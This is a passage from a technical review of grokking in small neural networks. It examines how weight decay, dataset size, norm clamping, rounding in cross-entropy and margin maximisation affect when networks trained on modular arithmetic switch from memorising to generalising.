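Several later experiments seem to contradict the theory's prediction of independence from weight decay. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, trained a transformer with only 11,856 parameters on small arithmetic tasks. As weight decay increased, the share of runs that generalised rose from 20% to 90% and then fell to zero. But the prediction concerns networks that have converged, and Ootani's runs may not have, since they lasted at most 1,500 epochs.

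The strength of weight decay matters under a fixed time limit because weaker decay means a longer delay. In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, halving the weight decay doubled the learning rate needed to grok. Weight decay shrinks the parameters at a rate set by the product of the learning rate and the weight decay, so one would expect this relationship if the networks that only memorised had run out of time. The median network that grokked reached 80% test accuracy after about 0.92/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay.

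*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports similar evidence from networks that learned two tasks at once. They took about 98,000 steps to grok with a weight decay of 0.1, and between 28,000 and 45,000 steps with decays of 0.2 to 0.3. If the 45,000 steps were at 0.2 and the 28,000 at 0.3, multiplying decay by time gives between 8,000 and 10,000 in each case. At these strengths, weight decay changed how fast the networks generalised but not whether they did.

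None of this explains why Ootani's success rate fell to zero at the strongest weight decay. The efficiency model is consistent with that result, because under a large enough penalty the total loss is lower if the network leaves the training data unfitted than if it keeps either circuit.

### Larger tests of the threshold

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of the data threshold in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They trained transformers on modular addition for 13 prime moduli and 10 sizes of training set, with 50 random starts for each combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. They measured how concentrated a network's internal activity was in its five strongest patterns, rather than test accuracy. This concentration rises when a network moves from memorising to a regular structure such as the trigonometric one.

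The change became sharper as the modulus grew, and it happened at about 39% of the table for all the moduli. In a follow-up with six moduli up to 397 and more closely spaced training fractions, the estimate was 42%. Bi and colleagues compared two curves for how the variation between random starts should grow with the modulus. The curve for a genuine transition fitted much better than the one for a gradual change that levels off.

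This confirms that there is a threshold, but it is probably not the one in Varma and colleagues' theory. At modulus 113, 39% of the table would be about 5,000 examples, which is at least five times the ungrokking figure. Bi and colleagues stopped training after 40,000 steps, while some of Varma and colleagues' networks took millions of epochs to generalise. Bi and colleagues also kept weight decay at 1 throughout, so they didn't test whether the threshold depends on it.

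It is also odd that the threshold stays at 39% of the table as the modulus grows. The table grows with the square of the modulus, but a trigonometric circuit needs only a few numbers for each symbol, so its complexity presumably grows more slowly, whether measured by norm or by volume. Both accounts would then predict that the threshold falls as a share of the table. Perhaps it stays constant because the time limit determines it, rather than the relative complexity of the circuits.

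Single runs are also unreliable near a threshold. Ootani found that changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order in which the computer adds numbers and so how it rounds them, reversed whether the network generalised in 49 of 300 runs. Even "deterministic" training is therefore sensitive to rounding, but the overall rate of generalisation didn't detectably change.

### Distillation below the threshold

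Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, used distillation to get networks to generalise from datasets that were too small for ordinary training. In distillation, a "student" network learns to match both the right answers and the answer probabilities of a trained "teacher". The teacher had grokked arithmetic modulo 113 using 35% of the table, and the student had to learn arithmetic modulo 107. The student matched the teacher's output at the operator symbol (plus or minus) instead of at the modulus symbol, so that it would learn something about addition in general and not about one modulus.

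Without a teacher, networks failed to generalise from 25% of the table or less, and at 20% they still failed after 30,000 iterations. With a teacher, students generalised from both 25% and 20% of the table, for addition and subtraction. Students generalised with or without weight decay, although weight decay improved the result. Without weight decay, their norms rose during training.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network that had grokked modulo 113 on modulo 107. With distillation, it did well on the new task even when trained on only 10% of the table, and it kept nearly all its accuracy on the old task. Without distillation, it soon lost its accuracy on the old task.

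Varma and colleagues trained a network from scratch on 1,532 examples, 12% of its table, and it generalised, though it needed 18 million epochs. Singh and colleagues' description of 25% as the point below which generalisation becomes impossible is therefore too strong. The 25% threshold is better understood as a limit on what networks learn within about 30,000 iterations.

| Experiment | Starting point | Length of training | Approximate threshold |
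|---|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, ungrokking | Network that already generalises | To convergence | 6–8% of the table |
| Varma and colleagues, semi-grokking | Random | Millions of epochs | 12–16% |
| Singh and colleagues, no teacher | Random | Up to 30,000 iterations | 25% |
| Bi and colleagues | Random | 40,000 steps | 39–42% |

The table is only a rough comparison, because the networks and the definitions of the threshold differ between rows. Still, all the datasets in the distillation experiments were larger than the ungrokking threshold. For modulo 107, that threshold would be roughly 700 to 900 examples if it is the same share of all input pairs, and even a 10% dataset has about 1,140. Distillation may therefore have helped the students find a solution that was already more efficient, in which case the results don't conflict with the efficiency theory's critical size. A stricter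 test would remove the teacher and continue training on the same small dataset, to see whether the student keeps what it learned.

### Which examples count

Two experiments suggest that the raw number of examples is the wrong thing to count. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) split the addition table modulo 97 in half, always keeping a + b and b + a in the same half. Their transformer grokked when trained on a random half of the table, but failed to grok on a symmetric half of the same size in ten runs with different random starts and splits. When they relaxed the rule so that only about 70% of mirror-image pairs stayed together, grokking gradually returned.

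If a + b and b + a count as the same sum, the symmetric half contains about 2,400 different sums and a random half about 3,500. A random sample of only 29% of the table would also contain about 2,400. The symmetric half may therefore behave like a much smaller dataset, from which the network would take far longer to generalise. Varma and colleagues mention that some memorising circuits treat a + b and b + a alike, and such a circuit would have fewer facts to store. A random split also makes the first step towards generalising easier, because half the test pairs have their mirror image in the training set.

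Tian and colleagues explain the failure geometrically, arguing that grokking requires the low-loss regions of the training and test data to overlap only partly, and that weight decay and learning rate only affect how a network reaches the overlap. Their explanation resembles the volume account but concerns how far the two regions overlap rather than how large they are, and they consider the volumes too hard to measure. It also comes close to restating that a network can fit the training set without generalising. Their runs weaken the case for slingshots as an explanation of grokking, because slingshots appeared with the symmetric split even though the network never grokked.

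Ootani found that the number of possible answers also affects how much training data a network needs to generalise. The task was to compute a × b + c × d from four digits and give the remainder after division by a modulus. Networks began to generalise when trained on 5–10% of the 10,000 possible inputs with modulus 7, and on 20–40% with modulus 10. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs succeeded with modulus 8, but only four of ten did with modulus 10. Changing the formula to (a + b) × (c + d) made little difference.

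If only the capacity needed for memorisation mattered, we would expect the opposite pattern. Each stored answer contains more information when there are more possible answers, so memorisation should lose its advantage with less training data. The generalising circuit must therefore also need more capacity at larger moduli, or take longer to find. The pattern has exceptions. For a simpler formula with 30% of the inputs used for training, no runs succeeded with modulus 5, but all ten did with modulus 6.

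### Larger networks and language

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) repeated the modulo-113 experiment with networks of different widths and found that wider ones needed fewer examples to generalise. Since these networks were trained from scratch, the extra width could have made the generalising circuit relatively more efficient or quicker to learn. Ungrokking experiments at several widths could distinguish between these explanations.

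There is much less evidence from language models. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) looked for a critical dataset size in simplified language models trained on film and business reviews. Ordinary training converged too fast to show any delay, so the experiments used weaker regularisation, larger initial weights and less data. Lyu and colleagues proved that, for some networks, large initial weights can cause a delay by themselves, so it is hard to attribute the result to competition between circuits.

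Varma expects semi-grokking in particular to be rare in realistic tasks, which usually involve many families of circuits instead of two evenly matched ones. In such tasks, more data might shift the balance between circuits gradually, with no single critical dataset size.

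## Experiments that set the weight norm directly

Changing the training set changes how much norm each circuit needs. Other experiments keep the data fixed and change the norm itself. They give strong evidence that the norm sets *when* a network generalises, but weaker and more mixed evidence that it decides *which* algorithm the network ends up with.

### Omnigrok's middle zone

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) multiplied a network's starting weights by a constant, and in some runs they also rescaled the weights to the same norm after every training step. When they plotted loss against the norm, training loss was L-shaped, high at small norms and close to zero at all larger ones, while test loss was U-shaped, lowest at intermediate norms. They inferred that generalising solutions concentrate around a spherical shell in parameter space, and that solutions outside it only fit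 the training data.

On this account, a network with large starting weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights. As in Lyu and colleagues' analysis, the delay before the network generalizes should be inversely proportional to the strength of the decay. This relationship held over roughly two orders of magnitude for a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113.

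Liu and colleagues then produced grokking on ordinary tasks. For handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. For film reviews, they used 1,000 examples and made the starting weights six times their usual size. The network fitted the reviews within 100 steps but didn't begin to generalise until about step 1,000, and the improvement was less sudden than in arithmetic. They also almost eliminated the delay in generalising on addition modulo 113 by holding the weight norm at 0.8 times its usual starting value.

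The shell is a less secure inference than the effect on timing. The plots show what the optimiser found at each norm in the time allowed, so they can't rule out generalising solutions further out. In a homogeneous network there certainly are some, since scaling it up doesn't change its answers. (How much of a shell of fixed norm generalises is a separate question, which takes sampling to answer.)

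Their account of why grokking is so dramatic in arithmetic is closer to the efficiency explanation. If the number embeddings are random, the rest of the network must learn on the order of p² separate cases for modulus p. If the embeddings are well ordered, it must learn only about p, so it can fit the data at a smaller norm.

### Clamping the norm

Truong and colleagues tested whether a network has to reach a particular norm before it generalises. They first trained two-layer networks without fixing the norm and recorded its value when test accuracy reached 90%. For addition modulo 59 with a weight decay of 1, this critical norm was about 55, and it varied by only 1–2% as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the addition table. It rose from 42 at modulus 29 to 67 at modulus 97, and it fell from 63 to 49 as they raised weight decay from 0.3 to 3. Taken alone, these results suggest that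 a network has to reach the critical norm before it generalises.

They then clamped the norm. Once a network had memorised its training set, they multiplied all its weights by a common factor after every step, which kept the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value. They used the same 16 random starts and data splits for every multiple. The networks generalised at whatever norm they were held at, but the wait varied enormously:

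| Held norm ÷ critical norm | Held norm | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

In a finer sweep, the time to generalise grew as e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the weight norm divided by its critical value. Each increase of 0.1 in ρ therefore multiplied the time by about 2.1. The formula held up to ρ = 1.25, but at ρ = 1.30 the time was about 30% shorter than predicted. Raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

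With the norm held at 1.30, no network generalised within 20,000 steps, and Truong and colleagues had earlier taken this to mean that a high norm prevents generalisation. All the networks generalised when trained for longer. Part of the right-hand side of Omnigrok's U-shaped curve may therefore come from stopping training too soon.

They repeated the clamp at moduli 31, 41, 53, 59 and 71, with 12 random starts for each setting. The exponent was between 7.1 and 7.9 for the four larger moduli. At modulus 31, networks held at 0.85 times the critical norm memorised the training set but didn't generalise within the time limit, so a norm can apparently be too small as well.

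Rescaling the weights once has little effect on the time a network takes to generalise. When Truong and colleagues set the norm to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its critical value and then released it, the norm drifted back, and the time to generalise stayed within about 15% of normal. When they held the norm fixed, the time varied 7.3-fold over a narrower range, from 0.90 to 1.15 times the critical value.

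Clamping the norm below the critical value sped up generalisation about as much as stronger weight decay would. Truong and colleagues think the delays above the critical norm are a different kind of effect, because no setting of weight decay reaches norms that high. Their results cast doubt on this, since networks with a weight decay of 0.3 generalised at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at 1.15.

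The effect also depends on the architecture. In a one-layer attention model, the exponent was about 15, twice as large. Adding layer normalisation, which resets the size of the activations, made the effect weak and unspecific. The size of the weights before such a layer no longer determines the size of the logits, so the total norm is much less meaningful.

### Why efficiency still matters at a fixed norm

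The clamp seems to remove the mechanism the efficiency explanation relies on. Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, and the clamp immediately scales them back up, so decay has almost no effect on a clamped network.

But the clamp itself makes norm scarce. A step that lowers the loss by enlarging some weights takes the network off the permitted sphere, and the rescaling then shrinks every weight to bring it back. One circuit can grow only at the expense of the others. For plain gradient descent with small steps, this works like weight decay of strength

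α_eff = −(θ · gradient of the loss) / ‖θ‖²

The numerator is the rate at which the loss would fall if all the weights grew in proportion.

Suppose that logits grow in proportion to the norm, and that the generalising circuit needs half the norm of the memorising one to produce the same logits. At a norm where the memorising circuit makes the right answer's logit 5 higher than each wrong answer's, the generalising circuit makes it 10 higher. With 112 wrong answers, the losses are 0.56 and 0.005, so switching to the generalising circuit lowers the loss by about 0.55. At twice that norm, the leads are 10 and 20 and the losses are 0.005 and 0.0000002, so switching lowers the loss by only about 0.005. For a network that relies on the memorising circuit, α_eff is about 170 times smaller at the larger norm.

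In Varma and colleagues' simplified model, the best mixture of the two circuits is the same whether training penalises the weight norm or fixes it, because both problems require finding the mixture that produces a given total of logits with the smallest weight norm.

The shrinking gain at larger norms explains the direction of the delay law but not its slope. Truong and colleagues trained with AdamW, which divides out most of the gradient's overall size, so a small gradient should slow training much less than the calculation suggests. They don't derive the exponent either.

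Experiments that directly limit the logits support the same conclusion. Yıldırım's *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes a transformer that rescales its activations (not its weights) to length 1 at every stage and also normalises its output weights. This model generalised on multiplication modulo 113 after about 2,200 epochs, while ordinary transformers took 28,000 to 31,000.

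Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested the components of this design in 960 runs. On addition modulo 113 with weight decay, rescaling the activations made networks generalise 8 to 37 times sooner, depending on the other settings. Several networks also generalised without rescaling, so it wasn't necessary. It wasn't sufficient on its own either, since no network generalised within 50,000 epochs in the 20 runs that used rescaling with neither weight decay nor normalised output weights.

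When the activations and the output weights both have length 1, no logit can exceed a fixed scale factor. With a factor of 1, the right answer's logit can lead the others by at most 2, so the loss never falls below about 2.8 and a larger lead would always reduce it. Hampton and colleagues found that networks with this factor generalised after 660 epochs on average. With a factor of 100, nine out of ten generalised, after an average of 7,400 epochs. A factor of 0.5 took 1,280 epochs, so smaller isn't always faster. Hampton and colleagues point out that these runs can't separate the effect of the spherical shape from that of the output's size. But the slowdown at large factors is what we would expect if the remaining loss drives the switch to generalising.

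### Does the norm decide which algorithm wins?

In the clamp experiments at modulus 59, networks held at any norm from 0.85 to 1.30 times the critical value all switched from memorising to generalising, so the norm did not determine which kind of solution they reached within that range. If the relative volumes of the two kinds of solution change with the norm, they did not change enough to reverse the outcome.

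In *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, Truong (2026) also tried to separate the size of the weights from their pattern. Truong took pairs of transformers that had not yet generalised and split each one's weights into a norm and a direction (the list of weights divided by its norm), then combined one network's norm with the other's direction and continued training. In all 40 recombinations, on addition and multiplication modulo 59, the final set of frequencies was closer to that of the network that had supplied the direction. A random direction at the same angle had no such effect. The norm moved the time of generalisation only about 30% of the way towards that of the network it came from.

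The result is not very surprising, because the norm is a single number and the direction contains everything else about the weights. It fits with He and colleagues' finding that the random initialisation determines which frequency dominates each neuron. The experiment compares only circuits that generalise, so it shows why a network learns one set of frequencies over another, but not why it learns arithmetic rather than a lookup table. Truong implanted the norm once and didn't hold it fixed, so the weak effect on timing is about what we would expect from the clamp study.

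Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, asked whether a small norm is enough for quick generalisation, or whether the network also needs the right subnetwork. They trained a network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, removed the smallest 60% of its weights, and reset the rest to their starting values. When they trained this subnetwork again, test accuracy rose almost together with training accuracy. A full network with its starting weights scaled down to the same norm took much longer to generalise. So did networks pruned equally heavily by standard methods that don't use a trained network. With a carefully chosen amount of pruning, the right subnetwork generalised even without weight decay.

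A small starting norm is clearly not sufficient. But Minegishi and colleagues tested the norm only weakly, because they matched it only at the start, and the clamp study found that the effect of rescaling the weights once does not last. A fairer comparison would hold both networks at the same norm throughout training. The subnetwork also carries information about the answer, since a network that had already generalised determined which weights to keep. The result is consistent with the efficiency explanation, because the subnetwork gives the slow-growing generalising circuit a head start.

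In another experiment, Minegishi and colleagues started from a memorising network and learned which weights to remove, without changing the others. Test accuracy reached 92% after 2,000 epochs. They present this as generalisation through structure alone, although removing weights also lowers the norm. Training with ordinary weight decay from the same starting point reached 100% by epoch 1,400.

### The same features in a different form

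The norm might affect how compactly a network stores its algorithm even when it doesn't change the algorithm. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) varied only the scale of the starting weights in a small network trained on addition modulo 113. Above about 0.4 times the usual scale, the network grokked. Below that, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Both kinds of network ended up with neurons that each responded mainly to one frequency.

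They differed in how many weights one could delete without losing accuracy. In steadily trained networks, smaller starting weights made the final network more compressible, while grokked networks were all about equally hard to compress. With stronger weight decay, Manning-Coe and colleagues could delete 95% of a steadily trained network's weights for a 5% drop in accuracy, though by then its frequency structure was breaking down. The advantage disappeared when they raised the batch size from 64 to 200. They saw no comparable pattern in a second task, telling ordered from disordered snapshots of a simulated magnet. The starting norm can therefore change the form of a solution, but only under some training conditions.

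Such comparisons depend on when the networks are measured. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) continued training clamped networks for up to 200,000 steps and tracked the effective rank of the embedding, roughly the number of independent directions it uses. In the networks that generalised fastest, the rank was about 50 when test accuracy reached 90% and later fell to about 7. This compression typically took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps, about as long as generalisation had taken. Across the networks that generalised fully, the rank at 90% test accuracy was usually three to five times its later value. In transformers, it was 1.3 to 1.5 times the later value.

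Measuring rank at the 90% mark also hid a difference between norms. Networks held at 1.00 and 1.05 times the critical norm had ranks of 46 and 48 at that point. The rank then fell to 12 in the networks at 1.05, but it stayed near 42 in those at 1.00, whose test accuracy stalled at about 99%. Both groups meet the clamp study's 90% criterion for generalisation.

In these two-layer networks, holding the norm higher consistently led to a lower final rank. The relation disappeared in a transformer, and when ordinary weight decay replaced the clamp, a higher norm was weakly associated with a higher rank, so the result is not good evidence that the norm shapes the final solution in general. At one low setting of weight decay, the norm roughly doubled long after the network had generalised, while the rank fell from 22 to 4. That network did not settle on Omnigrok's shell, and neither did Singh and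 colleagues' networks without weight decay, whose norm kept rising.

### Sweeps over the strength of weight decay

Researchers more often change the norm indirectly, by varying weight decay. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand small networks, nine for each combination of settings. Each network saw 1,200 strings of thirty 0s and 1s and had to say whether the number of 1s among the first three digits was odd. As weight decay increased, there were four outcomes:

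- The network only memorised.
- It memorised and later generalised.
- It generalised straight away.
- It learned nothing.

Training on this task penalised the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares, which favours setting the weights for the 27 irrelevant digits to zero. Most of the weights moved smoothly from one solution to the other. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the last connections to the irrelevant digits.

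*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* maps the outcomes in more detail for a small network trained on addition modulo 23. It covers 7,560 combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with weight decay applied as an ordinary squared penalty. It distinguishes networks that never fit the training data from those that fit it and then forget it. Weight decay was about ten times as strong in its example of forgetting as in its example of grokking.

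Here too, training may have stopped before some of the networks classed as memorising could generalise, so such maps don't necessarily show that weight decay determines which algorithm a network learns. The grokking example reached 90% test accuracy after 8,300 updates. If the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, the memorising example would need about 81,000.

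Pearce and colleagues report a result that does concern the choice of algorithm. When they trained the input and output matrices of a one-hidden-layer network directly on addition modulo 67, it failed to generalise, even with weight decay. It generalised only when they wrote at least one of the matrices as a product of two factors and applied the decay to those factors. The generalising solution uses few frequencies, but its multiplied-out matrices have high norms, so decaying them directly works against it. A squared penalty on two factors favours solutions built from few patterns, as in Boursier and colleagues' matrix example. Whether the trigonometric algorithm counts as efficient therefore depends on which parameters the decay acts on.

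## Grokking without weight decay

In the efficiency explanation, weight decay makes training favour the circuit with the smaller norm. But Power and colleagues' best-known run grokked without weight decay, and in several later experiments the parameter norm rose throughout training while test accuracy climbed from chance to near 100%. Defenders of the efficiency explanation can reply that gradient descent on cross-entropy moves towards efficient solutions by itself, even while the norm grows, but this reply fits some of the experiments much better than others.

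### Spikes in the training loss

In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) repeated Power and colleagues' setup without weight decay. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 450,000 parameters on modular division, using Adam and batches of 512 examples. It fitted the training set by about step 300, but accuracy on unseen pairs didn't start to improve until after step 100,000. In the meantime, the norm of the output layer's weights alternated between rapid growth and plateaus. Each period of growth ended in a sudden spike in the training loss (a slingshot), and jumps in test accuracy usually coincided with these spikes.

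They tested whether the slingshots mattered by varying ε, the constant that prevents division by zero in Adam. Smaller values gave more slingshots and earlier grokking. With ε = 10⁻⁵ there were no slingshots, and the network hadn't generalised after 500,000 steps. This comparison is confounded, though. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* that a large ε can end learning by itself, because Adam's steps shrink once the gradients are much smaller than ε.

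Thilak and colleagues suspected that steep curvature moves the network to a different region of parameter space, which would fit a volume explanation. Later work traces the spikes to rounding. In single precision, adding less than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. The usual cross-entropy code adds 1 to e^(−m), where m is the right answer's lead over all the wrong answers combined. Once m passes about 16.6, the sum rounds to 1 and the computed gradient for the right answer becomes exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong answers remain tiny but nonzero.

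*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this imbalance inflates the output weights and the features that feed them, until some examples fall back below the threshold. The gradients from those examples then return abruptly. Because Adam has adapted to near-zero gradients, it takes a step 40 to 50 times larger than the one before. Computing only the loss in double precision removed the spikes.

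In Liu and colleagues' own run on modular division without weight decay, test accuracy still rose with each spike, reaching 100% after 500,000 steps. They conjecture that the spikes help the network reach flatter solutions. But in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) report a spike that lowered test accuracy. They trained a two-layer network on a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay. With the standard loss, test accuracy reached 61% before a spike around step 1,250 cut it to 23%. With a version of the loss that avoids the rounding error, no spike occurred and accuracy rose to 85%.

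So, at least on that task, a network can make substantial progress towards generalising without weight decay or slingshots. Barron and colleagues suggest that the spikes help mainly in networks with layer normalisation before the output. In these networks, increasing the size of the weights leaves the logits unchanged but makes each later step smaller relative to the weights, as a lower learning rate would.

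### Squared error and lazy training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) used an even simpler setup in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on 90% of the 529 pairs for addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent, squared error and no weight decay. The network grokked while its norm rose.

Kumar and colleagues explain the delay in generalisation by "lazy" training, an early phase in which the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, as in Lyu and colleagues' analysis. Fixed random features are poorly suited to modular addition, so the lazy solution fails on unseen pairs. The network generalises later, when its features change. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant makes training lazier, and changing this constant alone could lengthen or remove the delay, including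 in a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy and AdamW. Kumar and colleagues argue that the large starting weights in *Omnigrok* delay generalisation for the same reason.

In their clearest example, a regression problem, the target is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs, but the network's starting features are mostly linear. A linear model with those features would need on the order of D² examples, while a network that can change its features needs only about D. When the number of examples is between the two, the network first fits the data with a linear function, which makes the test loss rise. Its neurons then line up with the hidden combination, and the test loss falls. The weight norm increases in this example too.

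A rising norm is a bigger problem for the efficiency explanation under squared error than under cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, larger logits can keep lowering the loss, so the norm may rise simply because the logits do. Squared error has a fixed target for each output. If two solutions fit the training data equally well, the one with the smaller norm is more efficient, but Kumar and colleagues' network moved to a larger norm.

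But the two solutions can't have fitted the data equally well. Gradient descent stops when the training loss reaches zero, and without weight decay the network doesn't then move along the zero-loss set, as Boursier and colleagues describe it doing with weight decay. Kumar and colleagues' network must therefore have been reducing a small remaining training loss while it generalised. This makes the comparison of norms less damaging to the efficiency explanation, which still doesn't account for why the features changed.

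The result also seems to depend on depth. Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise under squared error without regularisation.

### How rounding stops a network from generalising

Prieto and colleagues asked why cross-entropy so often fails to produce grokking without weight decay. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 40% of the addition table modulo 113, using full-batch AdamW with weight decay set to zero. With standard cross-entropy, test accuracy stayed at chance. With larger training sets, it began to rise but stopped when rounding had set the right answer's gradient to zero for a large share of the examples. Double precision delayed this plateau. In a separate control, they removed those gradients from a generalising network at epoch 6,000, and it stopped improving.

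Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the loss with StableMax, a function that grows only linearly. The same network, trained on the same 40% of the table, grokked still without weight decay, and its norm rose substantially. The output weights were concentrated on a few frequencies, as in networks trained with decay, although they call this check "very superficial".

Once a network gets every training answer right, the easiest way to lower cross-entropy is to scale up the weights, which causes the rounding problem. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed mostly in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layer. They built an optimiser that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights. A transformer trained with this optimiser on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps and had no memorising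 phase.

Prieto and colleagues present these results as evidence that grokking doesn't require a change in the weight norm. But their optimiser seems to support the efficiency explanation. If a network can't lower its loss by increasing its weight norm, it can do so only with weights that produce a larger lead at the same norm, which is what greater efficiency means.

Singh and colleagues also concluded from their distillation experiments that grokking doesn't depend on weight decay or a falling norm. Their evidence is weaker because they used StableMax throughout, and the networks whose norms they plotted had a teacher that had already generalised. With neither a teacher nor weight decay, their networks didn't grok within 15,000 iterations when trained on 30% of the table.

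### Why efficiency can improve while the norm rises

If a homogeneous network's logits grow as the L-th power of its norm, its normalised margin is

γ = (smallest lead on any training example) / ‖θ‖^L

Scaling the network's weights leaves γ unchanged. To reach a lead of m, the network needs a weight norm of (m/γ)^(1/L), so a higher γ means a more efficient network.

Suppose L = 2 and a memorising network has a norm of 10 and a lead of 5, so γ = 0.05. After more training, its norm is 20 and its lead is 40, so γ = 0.1. The norm has doubled, but if the new network were scaled down to a lead of 5, its norm would be only 7.1.

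Lyu and Li proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) that training without weight decay has this tendency. The theorem has four main conditions:

- The network is homogeneous and a smooth function of its parameters.
- The loss falls exponentially as the lead grows, as cross-entropy does.
- Training has already reached a loss low enough that every training example is right.
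- The steps are small enough.

From then on, a smoothed version of the margin γ never falls, and it approaches γ as the loss tends to zero and the norm grows without limit. The direction of the weights approaches solutions to the problem of reaching a given lead with the smallest norm, which Lyu and colleagues' networks also solve with weak weight decay. The guarantee is again only to first order, so the solution may not have the largest possible margin.

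A rough calculation, with ρ for the norm and the loss approximated as e^(−γρ^L), shows where the tendency comes from. A small step outwards, which scales up the weights, raises γρ^L in proportion to Lγρ^(L−1). A sideways step of the same length, which changes the weights' direction, raises it in proportion to ρ^(L−1) times the slope of γ. Both rates contain the same power of ρ, so however large the weights have grown, part of each gradient step still goes towards a better margin, as long as a nearby direction has one.

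### How slowly the margin improves

As the norm grows, a sideways step of a given length turns the weights through a smaller angle, so how far they turn depends on the factor by which the norm grows. The norm grows extremely slowly. Under plain gradient descent, the loss falls roughly as 1/t, so the lead grows only as log t. It reaches 10 at about t = 22,000 and 20 at about t = 490 million.

Lyu and colleagues measured the grokking delay in a two-layer network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, test accuracy jumped after about 10⁷ steps. Without weight decay, it rose gradually from near zero to 100% between t = 10^(10²) and t = 10^(10⁴), where t is the sum of the learning rates used so far. They could reach such large values of t only by dividing the learning rate by the current loss, which made the learning rate enormous as the loss shrank.

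In single precision, the standard loss rounds to zero at a lead of 16.6, which plain gradient descent would reach around t = 10⁷. Rounding would therefore stop the process long before the margin could have much effect. The theorem can't explain grokking in a feasible time in a network trained by plain gradient descent with ordinary step sizes and cross-entropy.

Adam increases the lead much faster, because its steps keep roughly the same length until the gradients shrink to about ε. Barron and colleagues' corrected loss lets the lead keep growing past the point where rounding would have interfered. In their runs, the lead never levelled off without weight decay, but with decay it settled at about log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸.

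### Deriving the trigonometric features

Margin maximisation can also predict the mechanism a network learns. Lyu and colleagues cite *Feature emergence via margin maximization* by Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2024), who assumed that training ends at the maximum margin and derived formulas for the weights of two-layer networks. For modular addition, the formulas are sines and cosines, the features that Nanda and colleagues found by reverse-engineering a transformer.

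The core of the argument is short if each neuron squares its input. A neuron with input weights u(a) and v(b) and output weights w(c) then adds (u(a) + v(b))² w(c) to the logit for c. The useful part is the product 2u(a)v(b)w(c). Its total over all pairs, at the right answer c = a + b, is proportional to

Σₖ UₖVₖWₖ

when the phases match, where Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ are the amounts of frequency k in the three lists of weights. The norm limits the sums of their squares. Under that limit, the total is largest when all three lists contain only one frequency, and the same one. Splitting each list equally between two frequencies gives 2 × (1/√2)³, or 0.71 of the maximum.

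A neuron that works like a lookup table responds to one value of a and one value of b, which spreads its weights evenly over all the frequencies. For modulus 113, its total lead is 7.5 times smaller than that of a single-frequency neuron with the same norm, but it concentrates that lead on one pair, while the single-frequency neuron spreads its lead over all 12,769 pairs. If we measure a network's size by the sum of its neurons' cubed norms, memorising n pairs requires n units, and the trigonometric solution requires 12,769/7.5, or about 1,700, however many pairs are in the training set.

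This calculation estimates the threshold in Varma and colleagues' argument about dataset size. The trigonometric solution becomes more efficient than memorisation at about 1,700 examples, and they observed thresholds between about 800 and 2,000. The agreement may be partly luck, since their networks were transformers and the calculation ignores cleverer ways to memorise.

A good margin also requires a lead over *every* wrong answer, so the network needs neurons for different frequencies. With equal amounts of all 56, the cosines add up to 56 at the right answer and −0.5 at each wrong one, so the lead is the same over every wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies. One possible reason for the difference is that Morwani and colleagues used the sum of cubes, which doesn't change when the same output is split among more neurons. Lyu and Li's theorem concerns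 the sum of squares, which is smaller when only a few of these neurons produce that output.

The derivation also uses the complete addition table, so there are no unseen pairs to generalize to. It explains why an efficient solution would consist of single-frequency neurons, but doesn't prove that gradient descent will find that solution from part of the table. Still, it derives a specific mechanism from a norm, which no volume calculation for modular addition has yet done.

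### Which runs the reply covers

| Runs without weight decay | Loss | Optimiser | Does the margin theorem apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent with growing steps | Yes |
| Thilak and colleagues | Cross-entropy with rounding errors | Adam | Only as a rough guide between spikes |
| Barron and colleagues | Corrected cross-entropy | Adam | Only as a rough guide |
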